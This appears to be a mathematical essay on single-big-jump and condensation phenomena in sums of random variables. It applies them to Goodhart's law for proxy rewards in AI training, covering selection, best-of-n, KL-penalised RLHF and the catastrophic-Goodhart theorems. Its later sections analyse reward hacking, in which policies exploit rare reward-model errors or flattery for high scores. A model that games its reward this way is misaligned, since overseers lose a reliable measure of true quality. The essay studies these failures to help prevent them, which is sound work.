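With many summands, the Gibbs principle requires a tilted density whose mean equals the average in question. The density proportional to exp(-x - √x) has mean 0.65. Tilting it gives a density proportional to exp(-(1 - s)x - √x), which has finite total mass only for s up to 1. At s = 1 the tilted density is exp(-√x)/2, which has mean 6. Tilting can therefore produce any average from 0.65 to 6, but none above 6.

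If n such summands average 10 and n is large, n - 1 of them behave like draws from the law with mean 6, and the remaining one is about 4n. This case combines a collective deviation, in which the law of every summand changes, with a single big jump.

The size of the jump follows from the results on stretched-exponential tails. Because the factor exp(-x) cancels, we can treat the summands as if they had density exp(-√x)/2. Their expected total is 6n, so their sum has to exceed it by 4n, far above the crossover scale n^(2/3). Ercolani, Jansen and Ueltschi (2015), in *Singularity analysis for heavy-tailed random variables*, derive precise probabilities for exact totals of integer-valued summands of this kind. Far above the crossover scale, their formula corresponds to one summand taking nearly the whole excess. The approach to this limit is fairly slow. For 10,000 summands, the formula for the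 probability of a jump combined with a collective deviation gives a most likely jump of about 37,800, when the whole excess is 40,000. For a million summands, the most likely jump is about 3.98 million out of 4 million.

The jump also explains why Cramér's rate function continues as a straight line beyond the point where tilting stops. For this density, I(a) is 4.52 at a = 6 and 4.52 + (a - 6) beyond it. The jump adds the term a - 6 because a jump of size (a - 6)n has a density of roughly exp(-(a - 6)n). The square root in the exponent becomes negligible after division by n.

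The critical mean is the largest mean that tilting can reach. It is infinite for exponential and gamma summands, and equals the ordinary mean for heavy-tailed summands, since no positive tilt exists for them. When the total is proportional to the number of summands n, how the summands split it depends on whether the average exceeds the critical mean, not on whether the tail is light or heavy. Two gamma summands with a = 0.1 usually split a total very unevenly, but a large number of them produce a high average collectively, because tilting can raise their mean without limit.

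### Condensation in one place or several

Janson (2011) develops the theory of the critical mean for balls in boxes in *Simply generated trees, conditioned Galton–Watson trees, random allocations and condensation*. The model has m balls in n boxes. Each number of balls in a box has a weight, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of the weights of its boxes. If the weights add up to 1, the numbers in the boxes are independent summands conditioned on the total m. Tilting the weights does not change the probabilities of the arrangements, because the total is fixed. The zero-range process is a case of this model, with particles as balls and sites as boxes.

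Let the average number of balls per box tend to λ as the number of boxes n grows, and let ν be the critical mean. Janson proves that if λ is at most ν, the fraction of boxes with k balls tends to the probability of k under the tilted law with mean λ. If λ is above ν, condensation occurs. The fraction then tends to the probability of k under the most strongly tilted law, which has mean ν, so boxes with moderate numbers of balls hold only about νn balls in total. The other (λ - ν)n balls are in a vanishing fraction of the boxes, each of which holds a very large number.

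With power-law weights, the missing balls collect in a single box, as in the zero-range process. If the weights fall like k^(-β) with β above 2, the second-fullest box holds on the order of n^(1/(β-1)) balls. For β = 4 and a million boxes, the fullest box holds on the order of a million balls and the second-fullest on the order of 100. *Condensation and extremes for a fluctuating number of independent random variables* (2020) contrasts this with exponential summands, for which the path of partial sums responds "elastically" to an unusually high or low total.

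With irregular weights, the critical mean still determines whether the excess balls condense, but not how many boxes they collect in. In one of Janson's examples, a box can hold only 0, 1 or 2 balls or one of an increasingly sparse sequence of larger numbers. The weight of each allowed number k is (k + 1)⁻⁴. There are n - 1 balls for n boxes and the critical mean is below 0.2, so most of the balls must condense. If n is itself an allowed number, no box can hold n balls, because there are only n - 1. The next smaller allowed number is a tiny fraction of n, so the excess balls spread over many boxes. If n is three times an allowed number, two boxes almost certainly hold a third of the balls each.

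### Heavy tails with a cap

Many real quantities have a cap. An insurance policy, for example, may limit the payment for a single claim. Any cap makes a distribution light-tailed, and if the cap stays fixed while the number of summands grows, the Gibbs principle applies. If the cap also grows, jumps can remain the most likely way to reach a large sum, but it may take more than one.

Kerriou and Mörters (2022), in *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs*, study n positive summands with a power tail x^(-α), where α is above 1 and each summand is capped at n. If the sum exceeds its expected value by 2.5n, exactly three summands make large jumps and the others stay ordinary. Two jumps can supply at most 2n, so a third is needed, and each of the three must be at least about n/2. In general, the number of jumps is the smallest that can produce the excess, because each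 jump multiplies the probability by a factor of about n^(1-α), which is one in a million for α = 3 and n = 1,000.

Rhee, Blanchet and Zwart (2017), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Lévy Processes and Random Walks*, find the same factor for events that involve the whole path of a random walk. For example, a walk that ends above n with no step larger than 0.6n needs two big jumps.

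A large cap doesn't guarantee that heavy-tailed formulas work well below it. In *Performance analysis with truncated heavy–tailed distributions*, Asmussen and Pihlsgård (2004) simulated the probability that an insurer's accumulated loss ever exceeds u when its claims are Pareto-distributed and capped at K. They compared the results with a light-tailed formula, in which the probability falls like exp(-γu), and with the single-jump formula. They tried tail exponents of 1.5 and 2.5, caps of 10, 100 and 1,000, and claims that used up 40% or 80% of the premiums. To their surprise, the light-tailed formula was nearly always more accurate, even for small u and large K.

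Although the light-tailed formula succeeds here, the losses it describes come from a series of jumps to the cap rather than many small increases. Asmussen and Pihlsgård prove that for large K the decay rate γ is approximately (α - 1)(log K)/K. Raising u by K therefore multiplies the probability by about K^(1-α), apart from logarithmic factors, which is also the order of the probability that at least one of K claims reaches the cap. The tilted law behind the formula barely changes the small claims, but it raises the share of capped claims from about K^(-α) to the order of (log K)/K.

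### Summands with a shared cause

Dependence between heavy-tailed summands can break the single-big-jump principle in two ways, which *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* distinguishes for two summands with the same distribution. The sum may often exceed x when neither summand does, or both summands may often exceed x together.

An additive shock shared by all summands can make their sum large without any one summand making up much of it. Let each of 100 summands be the sum of an individual part with tail x⁻³ and a common part with tail x⁻². The common part enters the sum 100 times, so it only has to exceed x/100, which has probability 10,000x⁻². The sum therefore exceeds x about 10,000 times as often as a given summand does, compared with 100 times for independent summands. One jump in the common part causes the large sum, although the summands alone would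 suggest many small deviations, since each supplies about 1% of the total. The same ambiguity arises when several components of a reward have a common cause.

If the tails are swapped, so that the individual parts have tail x⁻² and the common part has tail x⁻³, the principle holds for very large x. But with 100 summands, the common part remains the more likely cause of a large sum until x reaches about 10,000.

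In another example from the same paper, two summands share a random exponent b and, given b, are independent with tail exp(-x^b). If b is uniform between 0 and 1, very small values of b make both summands extremely heavy-tailed at once. When one summand exceeds a very high x, the other does too with probability 22%. (The paper prints the ratio for this probability upside down.) Exactly one summand exceeds x in about 87% of the large sums, and both do in nearly all the rest. The single-big-jump principle does hold if b has a positive lower limit below 1. It also holds for power tails with a common exponent that is uniform between 1 and 2, so a shared parameter doesn't always break it.

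A network example from Kerriou and Mörters shows that the mechanism can depend on what we count as a summand. Each of n points on a grid has a random radius with a heavy tail and sends a link to every point within that radius. We can find the total number of links by adding up either the links each point sends or the links each point receives. Suppose the total is 1.5n higher than expected. Two points then send nearly all the extra links, so the sum has two big jumps if we count links sent. These two points add at most two links to the number any other point receives, since each can send it at most one. No point receives a number comparable to n, so the deviation is collective if we count links received.

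### Three meanings of one big jump

Let S be the sum of two independent summands and M the larger of them. "One big jump" can mean that P(S > x) and P(M > x) have a ratio that tends to 1, that their logarithms do, or that M supplies nearly all of S when S is large. The four laws below show how these meanings come apart as x grows:

| Summands | P(S > x)/P(M > x) | log P(S > x)/log P(M > x) | Larger summand, given S > x |
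|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | tends to 1 | tends to 1 | above x by itself |
| Density proportional to exp(-x - √x) | tends to 4.4 | tends to 1 | above x, or short of it by a bounded amount |
| Exponential | grows like x/2 | tends to 1 | any share from one half to all |
| Standard Gaussian | grows without limit | tends to 1/2 | about x/2 |

*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) uses the version with equal tail probabilities, applied to particles that spread out from a common origin. It also states that particles with a finite speed or correlated movements need a different formulation.

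Requiring two probabilities to have asymptotically equal logarithms is much weaker than requiring the probabilities themselves to be asymptotically equal. For a sum S of n terms, each with mean zero and a power tail x^(-α), where α > 1, Rhee and colleagues note that log P(S > cn)/log n tends to -(α - 1) for every positive c. Doubling c makes the event about 2^α times rarer but leaves this limit unchanged.

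*On a transformation between distributions* (Xu, Scheutzow and Wang, 2014) uses a conditional definition of one big jump that Beck and colleagues introduced in 2013. Given that the sum S of two variables exceeds x, the probability that the larger variable exceeds x - K must approach 1 as first x and then K tends to infinity. Subexponential distributions satisfy this definition, but so do some light-tailed ones, such as the distribution with density proportional to exp(-x - √x).

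That density shows why the sum and its larger summand can have different tail probabilities even when a large sum comes from one jump. If the smaller summand is y, the larger one only has to reach x - y, which for large x is about exp(y) times as probable as reaching x. The average of exp(y) is 4.4, so the sum exceeds x 4.4 times as often as the larger summand does. One summand exceeds x by itself in only 23% of the large sums. In the rest, the larger summand falls slightly short of x and the smaller one makes up the difference.

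Among laws for which P(X > x + y)/P(X > x) tends to 1 for every fixed y, those that satisfy the conditional definition are exactly the subexponential ones. Without that condition, the class also includes heavy-tailed laws whose tails don't stay within constant factors of any subexponential tail (Xu, Scheutzow and colleagues, 2014, *On the structure of a class of distributions*).

Lehtomaa argues that the way summands divide a known total describes the phenomenon better than subexponentiality, which gives little information about that division. For positive summands, if the sum and the largest summand have asymptotically equal tail probabilities, then one summand makes up nearly all of a large total. This kind of jump in turn implies that the logarithms of the two tail probabilities are asymptotically equal. But equal logarithms don't imply a jump. They also occur with two exponential summands,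 where the larger is as likely to make up 50% to 75% of a given large total as 75% to 100%.

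## Which of two unlike summands absorbs the excess

In most of the results so far, the summands are copies of one random variable, so each is equally likely to make the jump. A proxy reward U = V + X has two summands with different distributions, the true value V and the error X. When U is very large, these distributions determine which summand accounts for the excess.

A simple model of optimisation is selection, which means keeping only the outcomes whose proxy reward is at least t and then raising t. For example, a person selects when they generate many answers and pick one at random from those that score at least t. Training with a KL penalty is a different procedure. We assume that V and X are independent until the last part of this section.

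### The balance rule

As before, let the cost of a value be the negative logarithm of its density, and write c_V and c_X for the two cost functions. If the total is exactly t and V supplies v of it, the cost is c_V(v) + c_X(t - v). At the cheapest split, moving a little of the total from one summand to the other must leave the cost unchanged, so

c_V′(v) = c_X′(t - v).

Suppose V and X are independent and have log-concave densities. Then, for a fixed sum V + X, a split is the most likely one if a small increase in V would reduce V's log-density by as much as the same increase in X would reduce X's.

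A standard Gaussian V has cost v²/2 and marginal cost v. The most likely V is therefore equal to the marginal cost of X, which gives the following values for a total of exactly t:

| Density of X | Marginal cost of X | V at t = 10 | V at t = 100 | V at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| like exp(-x³) | 3x² | 8.3 | 94 | 982 |
| Gaussian, variance 1 | x | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| like exp(-x^1.5) | 1.5√x | 3.8 | 13.9 | 46 |
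| exponential, rate 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto with tail x⁻³ | 4/x | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

For a Gaussian X with variance σ², the rule gives V the share t/(1 + σ²), so V grows in proportion to t however noisy the proxy is. But V and U become almost uncorrelated among the selected outcomes. With two standard Gaussians, their correlation falls roughly like √2/t, because the selected totals all lie just above t while V still varies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case benign because the true value still rises even though the proxy stops being informative.

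Densities like exp(-x³) and exp(-x^1.5) belong to the family exp(-x^β) with β above 1, which *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (2017) describes as the most standard class with tails lighter than exponential. If β is above 2, the Gaussian V has the heavier tail and makes up nearly the whole total. If β is between 1 and 2, V grows like βt^(β-1), which is about 1.5√t for β = 1.5. V then increases without limit but makes up a vanishing share of the total.

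If the error X is exponential with rate λ, the true value V stops growing as the total t increases. Given the total, the density of V is proportional to exp(-v²/2) × exp(λv) for v below t. Apart from a negligible cut-off at t, this is the standard Gaussian tilted by λ, with mean λ and variance 1. Raising t from 100 to 1,000 therefore adds about 900 to the average error and leaves the average true value almost unchanged.

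Other errors have a similar effect. When X supplies most of the total, −log P(X > x) is almost linear for x near t, so V follows its original law exponentially tilted by the slope at t. The relation is exactly linear when X is exponential. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves a result of this kind for an exponential error with rate λ and a true value that is uniform between 0 and 1. Once the threshold reaches 1, the mean of V stays fixed at 0.66 for λ = 2 and 0.90 for λ = 10. A small exponential error (large λ) therefore does little harm, but raising the threshold further never brings the mean of V to its maximum of 1.

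### When costs are concave

The last row of the table needs a further check, because the negative log-density of a Pareto variable is concave and the balance rule finds only a local optimum. The alternative is for V to supply nearly all of the total. For a Gaussian V and a total of 100, this gives a negative log-density of about 5,000, compared with about 17 for an error of 100. The error therefore absorbs the excess, and V is hardly tilted because the slope of the error's negative log-density tends to zero. The same holds for every subexponential X when V is Gaussian, and V keeps its original distribution in the limit.

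If V is instead subexponential and the error has a sufficiently lighter tail, V accounts for the whole excess and the error keeps its original distribution. Selecting for a large sum then selects almost perfectly for large V.

If both summands have power tails with the same exponent, either can supply the jump. When P(V > x) is about ax^(-α) and P(X > x) is about bx^(-α), V supplies it with probability a/(a + b). With equal tails x⁻³, V is ordinary in half of the outcomes selected for a total of at least t and averages 1.5t in the other half. Its mean over all the selected outcomes is about 0.75t, which makes selection look more reliable at raising V than it is.

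With power tails, a difference in scale changes only the odds of which summand produced the jump. If the error X is distributed like 2V and the exponent is 3, the odds are 8 to 1 that the jump came from X, whatever the total t is. With stretched-exponential tails, the same difference in scale makes the probability that the jump came from X approach 1 as t grows. If P(X > x) = exp(-√x) and X is again distributed like 2V, then P(V > x) = exp(-√(2x)). At a total of 1,000, the jump comes from V in only about one case in 500,000.

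Requiring a large total can also raise the mean of V substantially while barely changing its distribution. Let P(V > x) = x^(-2.5) and P(X > x) = x⁻² for x above 1. When the total is at least 10,000, the jump comes from V in only 1% of cases, but V averages nearly 17,000 in those cases. Its overall mean is therefore about 167, compared with 1.67 without selection. As the threshold t grows, the probability that the jump comes from V tends to zero, but the mean of V grows like √t. The mean returns to its original value only if the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t.

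### Two theorems about selection

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their May 2023 forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa asked when this happens in the model U = V + X. One of their examples was people rating AI-written plans for alignment research to choose among them. They gave the proofs in a follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), and the results became Theorems 5 and 6 of the paper by Kwa and colleagues.

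Theorem 5 concerns heavy-tailed errors. Suppose that

- V and X are independent
- V has a finite mean
- X is subexponential
- t^p × P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to zero for some p above 1.

Then E[V | V + X ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, because extreme selection on the proxy achieves no more than choosing at random.

The proof starts from the density of V among the selected outcomes, which is proportional to its original density times P(X > t - v). Dividing by P(X > t) gives a weight

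Q(v) = P(X > t - v)/P(X > t),

which equals 1 at v = 0. The aim is to show that these weights don't change the mean of V in the limit. Take a function h(t) that tends to infinity so slowly that shifting the level t by h(t) barely changes the tail of X. Such a function exists for every subexponential law. The values of V then fall into four regions:

- **Below -h(t).** The weight is at most 1, and a variable with finite mean has almost none of its mean this far out.
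- **Between -h(t) and h(t).** The weight is close to 1 throughout, by the choice of h, so V keeps its original distribution here. In the limit this region contains all the probability.
- **Between h(t) and t - h(t).** Both V and X have to be moderately large. For subexponential variables this is much rarer than one jump, and V's tail is lighter still.
- **Above t - h(t).** V makes the jump itself. The contribution to the mean is at most E[V; V > t - h(t)]/P(X > t), where the numerator counts V only when it exceeds t - h(t). The fourth hypothesis makes this ratio tend to zero.

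(In the third region, the published proof replaces v by its upper bound t and then relies on a bound that can fail when h grows slowly. Keeping the factor v in the integral closes the gap, so the theorem stands.)

Theorem 6 concerns errors with very light tails. Suppose that V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and

P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then E[V | V + X ≥ t] tends to infinity. V can have any tail, light or heavy.

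To prove this, take any level c and compare outcomes with V below c to outcomes with V above c + 1. X must exceed t - c when V is below c, but exceeding t - c - 1 is enough when V is above c + 1. By the hypothesis, the probability that X exceeds t - c becomes negligible compared with the probability that it exceeds t - c - 1, so V is almost never below c among the selected outcomes. Since c was arbitrary, V grows without limit in these outcomes.

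The ratio in the hypothesis of Theorem 6 is a discrete version of the marginal cost. It tends to 0 for a Gaussian error and for one with density like exp(-x^1.5), whose marginal costs grow without limit, and to 1 for a subexponential error. An exponential error has the ratio exp(-λ) at every t. Theorem 6 rightly excludes it, because the gain in V levels off. The theorem also excludes the density proportional to exp(-x - √x), which produces single jumps despite being light-tailed. The ratio for this density tends to exp(-1), and a standard Gaussian V ends up with mean 1. A light-tailed error therefore does not guarantee unlimited gains from selection.

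A tail that falls faster than any exponential isn't enough either if it falls in large steps. The follow-up post notes that the mean of V may then have no limit. For example, let X take only the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(-x^1.1), and let V be standard Gaussian. At t = 1,024, X is almost certainly 1,024 and V only has to be positive, so the mean of V is 0.8. At t = 1,044, V is much more likely to supply the missing 20 than X is to reach its next value, 2,048, so V averages about 20. By t = 1,100, X is more likely to be 2,048, and the mean of V is back near zero.

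### A gain that rises and then falls

Theorem 5 describes only the limit. At moderate thresholds, selecting on a proxy with a heavy-tailed error can work well.

Let V be standard Gaussian. One outcome in 1,000 contains an exploit, independently of V. The error is Pareto-distributed with tail x⁻² in outcomes with an exploit and standard Gaussian in the rest.

| Threshold t | Mean V without exploits | Mean V with exploits | Share of selected outcomes with an exploit |
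|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1% |
| 4 | 2.21 | 2.16 | 3% |
| 5 | 2.68 | 2.27 | 19% |
| 6 | 3.15 | 1.11 | 73% |
| 8 | 4.12 | 0.27 | more than 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.21 | more than 99.9% |

Up to a threshold of t = 4, the exploits make almost no difference. The mean of V peaks at about 2.3 near t = 4.7, and nearly all of the gain is gone by t = 8. Someone who tested the proxy only at thresholds up to 4 would see steady improvement and little sign of the collapse.

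The turning point depends on how common and how large the extreme errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for errors with thick tails is that selecting a fraction smaller than √(ρ⁻² - 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true value. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. In the example above, selection keeps helping until about 1 outcome in 2,000 remains, because exploits are rare.

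The rise and decline also appear in simulations. Kwa and colleagues drew N independent pairs of V and the error X, kept the pair with the highest sum, and repeated this 100 times for each N, from 1 to 65,536. V had standard deviation 2 and followed either a Gaussian or a Student-t distribution, which has a power-law tail. When the error was Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the average V of the selected pairs rose steadily with N. With log-normal and Student-t errors, it rose at first, but in five of six combinations it began to decline at an N of around 100 to 1,000. In the sixth, it peaked only near the largest N. With a Lévy-distributed error, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, the average V never rose noticeably above zero.

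A similar example from health research shows that this can happen without either party knowing about exploits. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) imagines trials of treatments whose true quality is standard Gaussian. The measurement noise has standard deviation 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half, and the reader of a result doesn't know which kind of trial produced it. The expected quality rises to about 0.64 at a measured result of 2.6, because results of this size often come from accurate trials. It then falls to about 0.52 near 4.5, where most results come from noisy trials, and rises again because even a noisy measurement carries some information.

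When Neyman instead lets the noise level follow a log-normal distribution, the expected quality no longer recovers. It peaks at 0.57 when the measured result is about 2.8, then declines, because a more extreme result is mainly evidence that the trial was extremely noisy.

### The independence premise

If V and the error X are independent, selecting for V + X ≥ t never lowers the mean of V. For any fixed error x, the condition V + x ≥ t means that V is at least t - x, and requiring a variable to exceed a level can't lower its mean. Since this holds for every x, it also holds after averaging over x. So the "catastrophe" in Theorem 5 is that optimisation fails to raise the mean of V. Optimisation can lower that mean only if V and X are dependent.

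Thomas and Kwa wrote that independence is one of their post's strong assumptions and that real cases violate it. For example, more ambitious plans may have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, which makes both V and X more variable. Dependence can also help, since some very good work, such as a formal proof, is unusually easy to check.

One reader of the post thought that catastrophic failures were much more likely to come from an error that depends on the value than from an independent, heavy-tailed one. Another argued that a proxy typically matches the value in the circumstances for which people chose it, but can be unrelated or even opposed to it elsewhere. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. On this view, X is nothing like random noise added to V.

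In reply, the authors defended independence as a reasonable toy model. Some features of a plan raise its rating because they make it better, such as a solution to a real technical problem. Others raise the rating without improving the plan, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone. The authors thought the features behind very large errors, such as a trick that gets the rater to type in a huge number, would probably have little effect on V. They also expected a weaker assumption would be enough, perhaps that X has a light tail given each value of V.

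An error that is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V does not guarantee that selecting for a high sum V + X gives a high V. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard Gaussian, and the error X is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4 if V is between -1 and 1, and zero otherwise. For the sum to reach a high threshold t without an error, V has to reach t by itself, which is far less likely than an ordinary V with a large error. Nearly all selected outcomes therefore have V between -1 and 1. If the error were independent of V, with variance 4, the mean of V at t = 100 would be 20.

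(The paper gives the limit of V's mean as 0, but it is 1. Within the noisy range, a larger V leaves less for the error to supply, and this advantage grows with t. The mean is about 0.57 at t = 10 and 0.96 at t = 100. The conclusion that V stays bounded is unaffected.)

The counterexample is uncomfortable because selection fails even though the only change from the independent case is the removal of errors, which makes outcomes with a high V easier to judge. In the independent Gaussian case, selection succeeds partly because good outcomes are overestimated as often and by as much as mediocre ones. Without that overestimation, good outcomes no longer get the highest scores.

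Dependence can also push V below its original mean. The follow-up post shows how to do this for any V with a finite mean and no lower limit. In one version, V is standard Gaussian and the error is zero when V is positive. When V is negative, the error is exp(|V|) or -exp(|V|) with equal probability, so it still averages zero at every V. A high score then most likely comes from a very bad outcome with a huge positive error. The mean V of the selected outcomes is about -4.8 at t = 100 and -9.3 at t = 10,000, and it keeps falling as t grows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that V can fall without limit even if the error has the same variance at every V, as long as the error's tail is thickest where V is worst.

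Majka and El-Mhamdi work out an example where V falls to its minimum. V is exponential with mean 1, and the error is always at least 1, with

P(X > x | V) = exp(-V(x^α - 1)).

Averaging over V gives the power tail x^(-α). A large error is mostly a sign that V is close to zero, and the mean of V among the selected outcomes falls like t^(-α). For α = 2, this mean is about 1/10,000 at t = 100, whereas under independence it would return to 1. A lighter tail makes the mean fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. With α = 2, the error has a Gaussian-like tail at every fixed V above zero, so someone testing at any one level of quality would find only light tails.

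Dependence matters less when V and X are jointly Gaussian. If they have variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that V grows like

t × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They assume V has the larger variance, which keeps V's share positive for every possible covariance. If the error has the larger variance, V's share can be negative. With a = 1 and b = 4, V averages about 20 at t = 100 when c = 0, 0 when c = -1, and about -25 when c = -1.5. So even in the Gaussian case, light tails don't rule out active harm if large errors tend to accompany low value.

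Kwa and colleagues use dependence between error and true quality to explain an earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that training too hard against a learned reward model lowers true quality. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, which should have prevented such a decline if error and quality were independent. They suggest that policies optimised for high error may activate features of the reward model that are undesirable in themselves. One remedy they propose is to look for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people want, so that the outputs with the largest errors are no worse than the rest.

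## From conditioning to optimisation

The theorems about sums describe a large total that occurs by chance, or that someone finds by discarding all smaller totals. Training instead changes the probabilities of a model's outputs. How far the theorems still apply depends on the optimisation method and on where one looks for the jump.

### Three places for a jump

A policy's reward can jump within an output, across outputs or across training steps.

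The reward of a single text may be a sum of components, such as scores for accuracy, clarity and tone. A jump within an output means that one component supplies nearly all of a high total. The sum theorems apply directly only in this setting, where the components are the summands.

A policy's expected reward is an average over all the texts it might write. In a jump across outputs, most of the gain in this average comes from very rare texts, perhaps one in a million, that have enormous scores, while the other texts stay as they were.

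In a jump across training steps, most of the gain arrives within a small part of the run. The total gain is again a sum, but each step starts from the policy that the previous steps produced, so the gains are not independent and do not all come from the same fixed distribution.

One of these jumps can occur without the others. For example, if a reward model overrates flattery, training might slowly add flattery to every text. One component, flattery, then accounts for the gain within each output, but no single output or training step stands out.

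### Conditioning and best-of-n

For a fixed prompt, let U be the proxy reward of an output. Conditioning on U being in the top fraction p removes all other outputs and multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/p. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore -log p, or 4.61 nats for the top 1%.

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that the scores have a continuous distribution, and replace each score with its rank y, the probability that a fresh output scores lower. For the base model, y is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such ranks has density ny^(n-1), and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

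D(best-of-n‖base) = log n + (n - 1)E[log y] = log n - (n - 1)/n,

because E[log y] is -1/n under the new density. For n = 100 this is 3.62 nats.

Many papers have treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound when the set of outputs is finite. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

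The formula is too high by at most 2n(n - 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. With δ = 10⁻⁹ and n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long, varied texts, but it can be far off for short answers that come up repeatedly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to infinite sets of outputs and to other divergences.

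### Reward minus a KL penalty

With the usual KL penalty, RLHF maximises E_R[U] - βD(R‖P), where P is the base model's law over outputs and R is the policy's. Let Λ(s) be the logarithm of E[exp(sU)] under P, and let Q be the tilted law with parameter 1/β, which gives each output the extra weight exp(U/β). The identity that showed why tilting minimises the KL divergence also holds for outputs. With s = 1/β, it rearranges to

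E_R[U] - βD(R‖P) = βΛ(1/β) - βD(R‖Q).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on R, and the second is largest when R = Q. The tilted law is therefore the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result in this way and states the condition it needs, which is that E[exp(U/β)] is finite. Any reward with an upper limit meets it. (At the very edge of the range where this expectation is finite, the tilted law can have an infinite mean, and then no policy attains the supremum.)

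For a standard Gaussian reward, the best mean at a divergence of D nats is √(2D), so it is easy to see how much reward the other two methods give up:

| Method | KL divergence | Mean reward | Mean of the tilted law at the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top 1% | 4.61 | 2.67 | 3.03 |
| Best of 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |

Best-of-N comes closer to the KL-constrained optimum when the reward is a sum over many parts. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) study texts of m independent tokens (the pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time) whose bounded rewards add up. If the KL budget is mδ, the optimum tilts every token's distribution in the same way, because exp(sU) splits into one factor per token. Best-of-N with N = exp(mδ) has nearly the same effect, and its KL divergence from the optimum, divided by m, tends to zero as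 m grows. Optimisation thus produces the same collective pattern that the Gibbs principle describes for conditioning. However, best-of-N needs an impractical number of samples for long texts, about 10¹³ for 100 tokens with δ = 0.3.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to tokens that form a Markov chain. It also shows that, for a single draw, best-of-n and tilting give exactly the same distribution only if the reward U has an upper limit b and the shortfall b - U is exponentially distributed. In that case, the smallest of n shortfalls is also exponential, with n times the rate, and a suitable tilt produces the same distribution.

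Best-of-N and tilting can also give similar results in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaces best-of-N with tilting and finds that true quality still grows like the square root of log M, where M is the number of human or simulated comparisons behind the reward model. But the experiment tilts a pool of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, so it can't reveal exploits much rarer than one in 8,192.

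### Heavy-tailed rewards

If U is heavy-tailed, the tilted law doesn't exist for any β. Instead, Kwa and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed law with a finite mean, there is another law with both an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

The construction raises the total probability of all values above a high level t to c/t, keeps their relative probabilities, and scales down the probabilities of the remaining values. The values above t then contribute at least c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about c/t times -log P(U > t). For a heavy tail, -log P(U > t) is small compared with t at suitable high levels, so the divergence can be made arbitrarily small while c stays fixed.

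Suppose the probability of exceeding x is x⁻² for x above 1, and take t = 10⁶ and c = 1. Values above a million have probability 10⁻¹² under the original law and 10⁻⁶ under the new one. The mean rises by about 2, compared with the lower bound of about 1, because values above a million average two million. Raising their probability contributes 10⁻⁶ × log(10⁶), or about 1.38 × 10⁻⁵ nats, to the KL divergence. Scaling down the probabilities of the other values subtracts about 10⁻⁶, so the total is about 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ nats. With t = 10⁹, the same rise in the mean requires a KL divergence of only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats.

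The trick fails for an exponential distribution with mean 1, where -log P(U > t) equals t. Raising the mean to 2 with it takes about 0.80 nats at t = 20 and close to 1 nat at very high t, whereas tilting takes 0.307 nats.

By Theorem 2, if the tail is light, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded rise in the mean, and this rise tends to zero as the divergence does. This also follows from Kullback's inequality, which bounds the new mean by (D + Λ(s))/s for every positive s with finite Λ(s). For a standard Gaussian, a divergence of 1.28 × 10⁻⁵ nats can raise the mean by at most 0.005.

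Theorem 3 turns the new law of rewards into a policy for a language model. It reweights whole texts according to their reward alone, so the KL divergence between the new and original laws is the same for texts as for rewards. The model then writes each token with its probability under the reweighted law, given the preceding text. This works because each action has a deterministic effect, appending a token, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

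Together, these theorems describe a jump across outputs. If V is light-tailed, the policies that Theorem 3 constructs can hardly raise the mean of V, because their KL divergence is small. This holds whether or not V and the error X are independent.

A larger β doesn't remove the problem, since a policy with mean reward M and divergence ε scores M - βε, and M has no limit. Other high-scoring policies may combine rare exploits with a large improvement in V, so the objective alone doesn't determine V. Kwa and colleagues think V is more likely to stay near its original level if developers cap the KL divergence. More extreme exploits then use up more of the allowed divergence, and training can make room for them by exploiting less often or by giving up quality. Once exploits supply nearly all of the reward, giving up quality barely lowers it.

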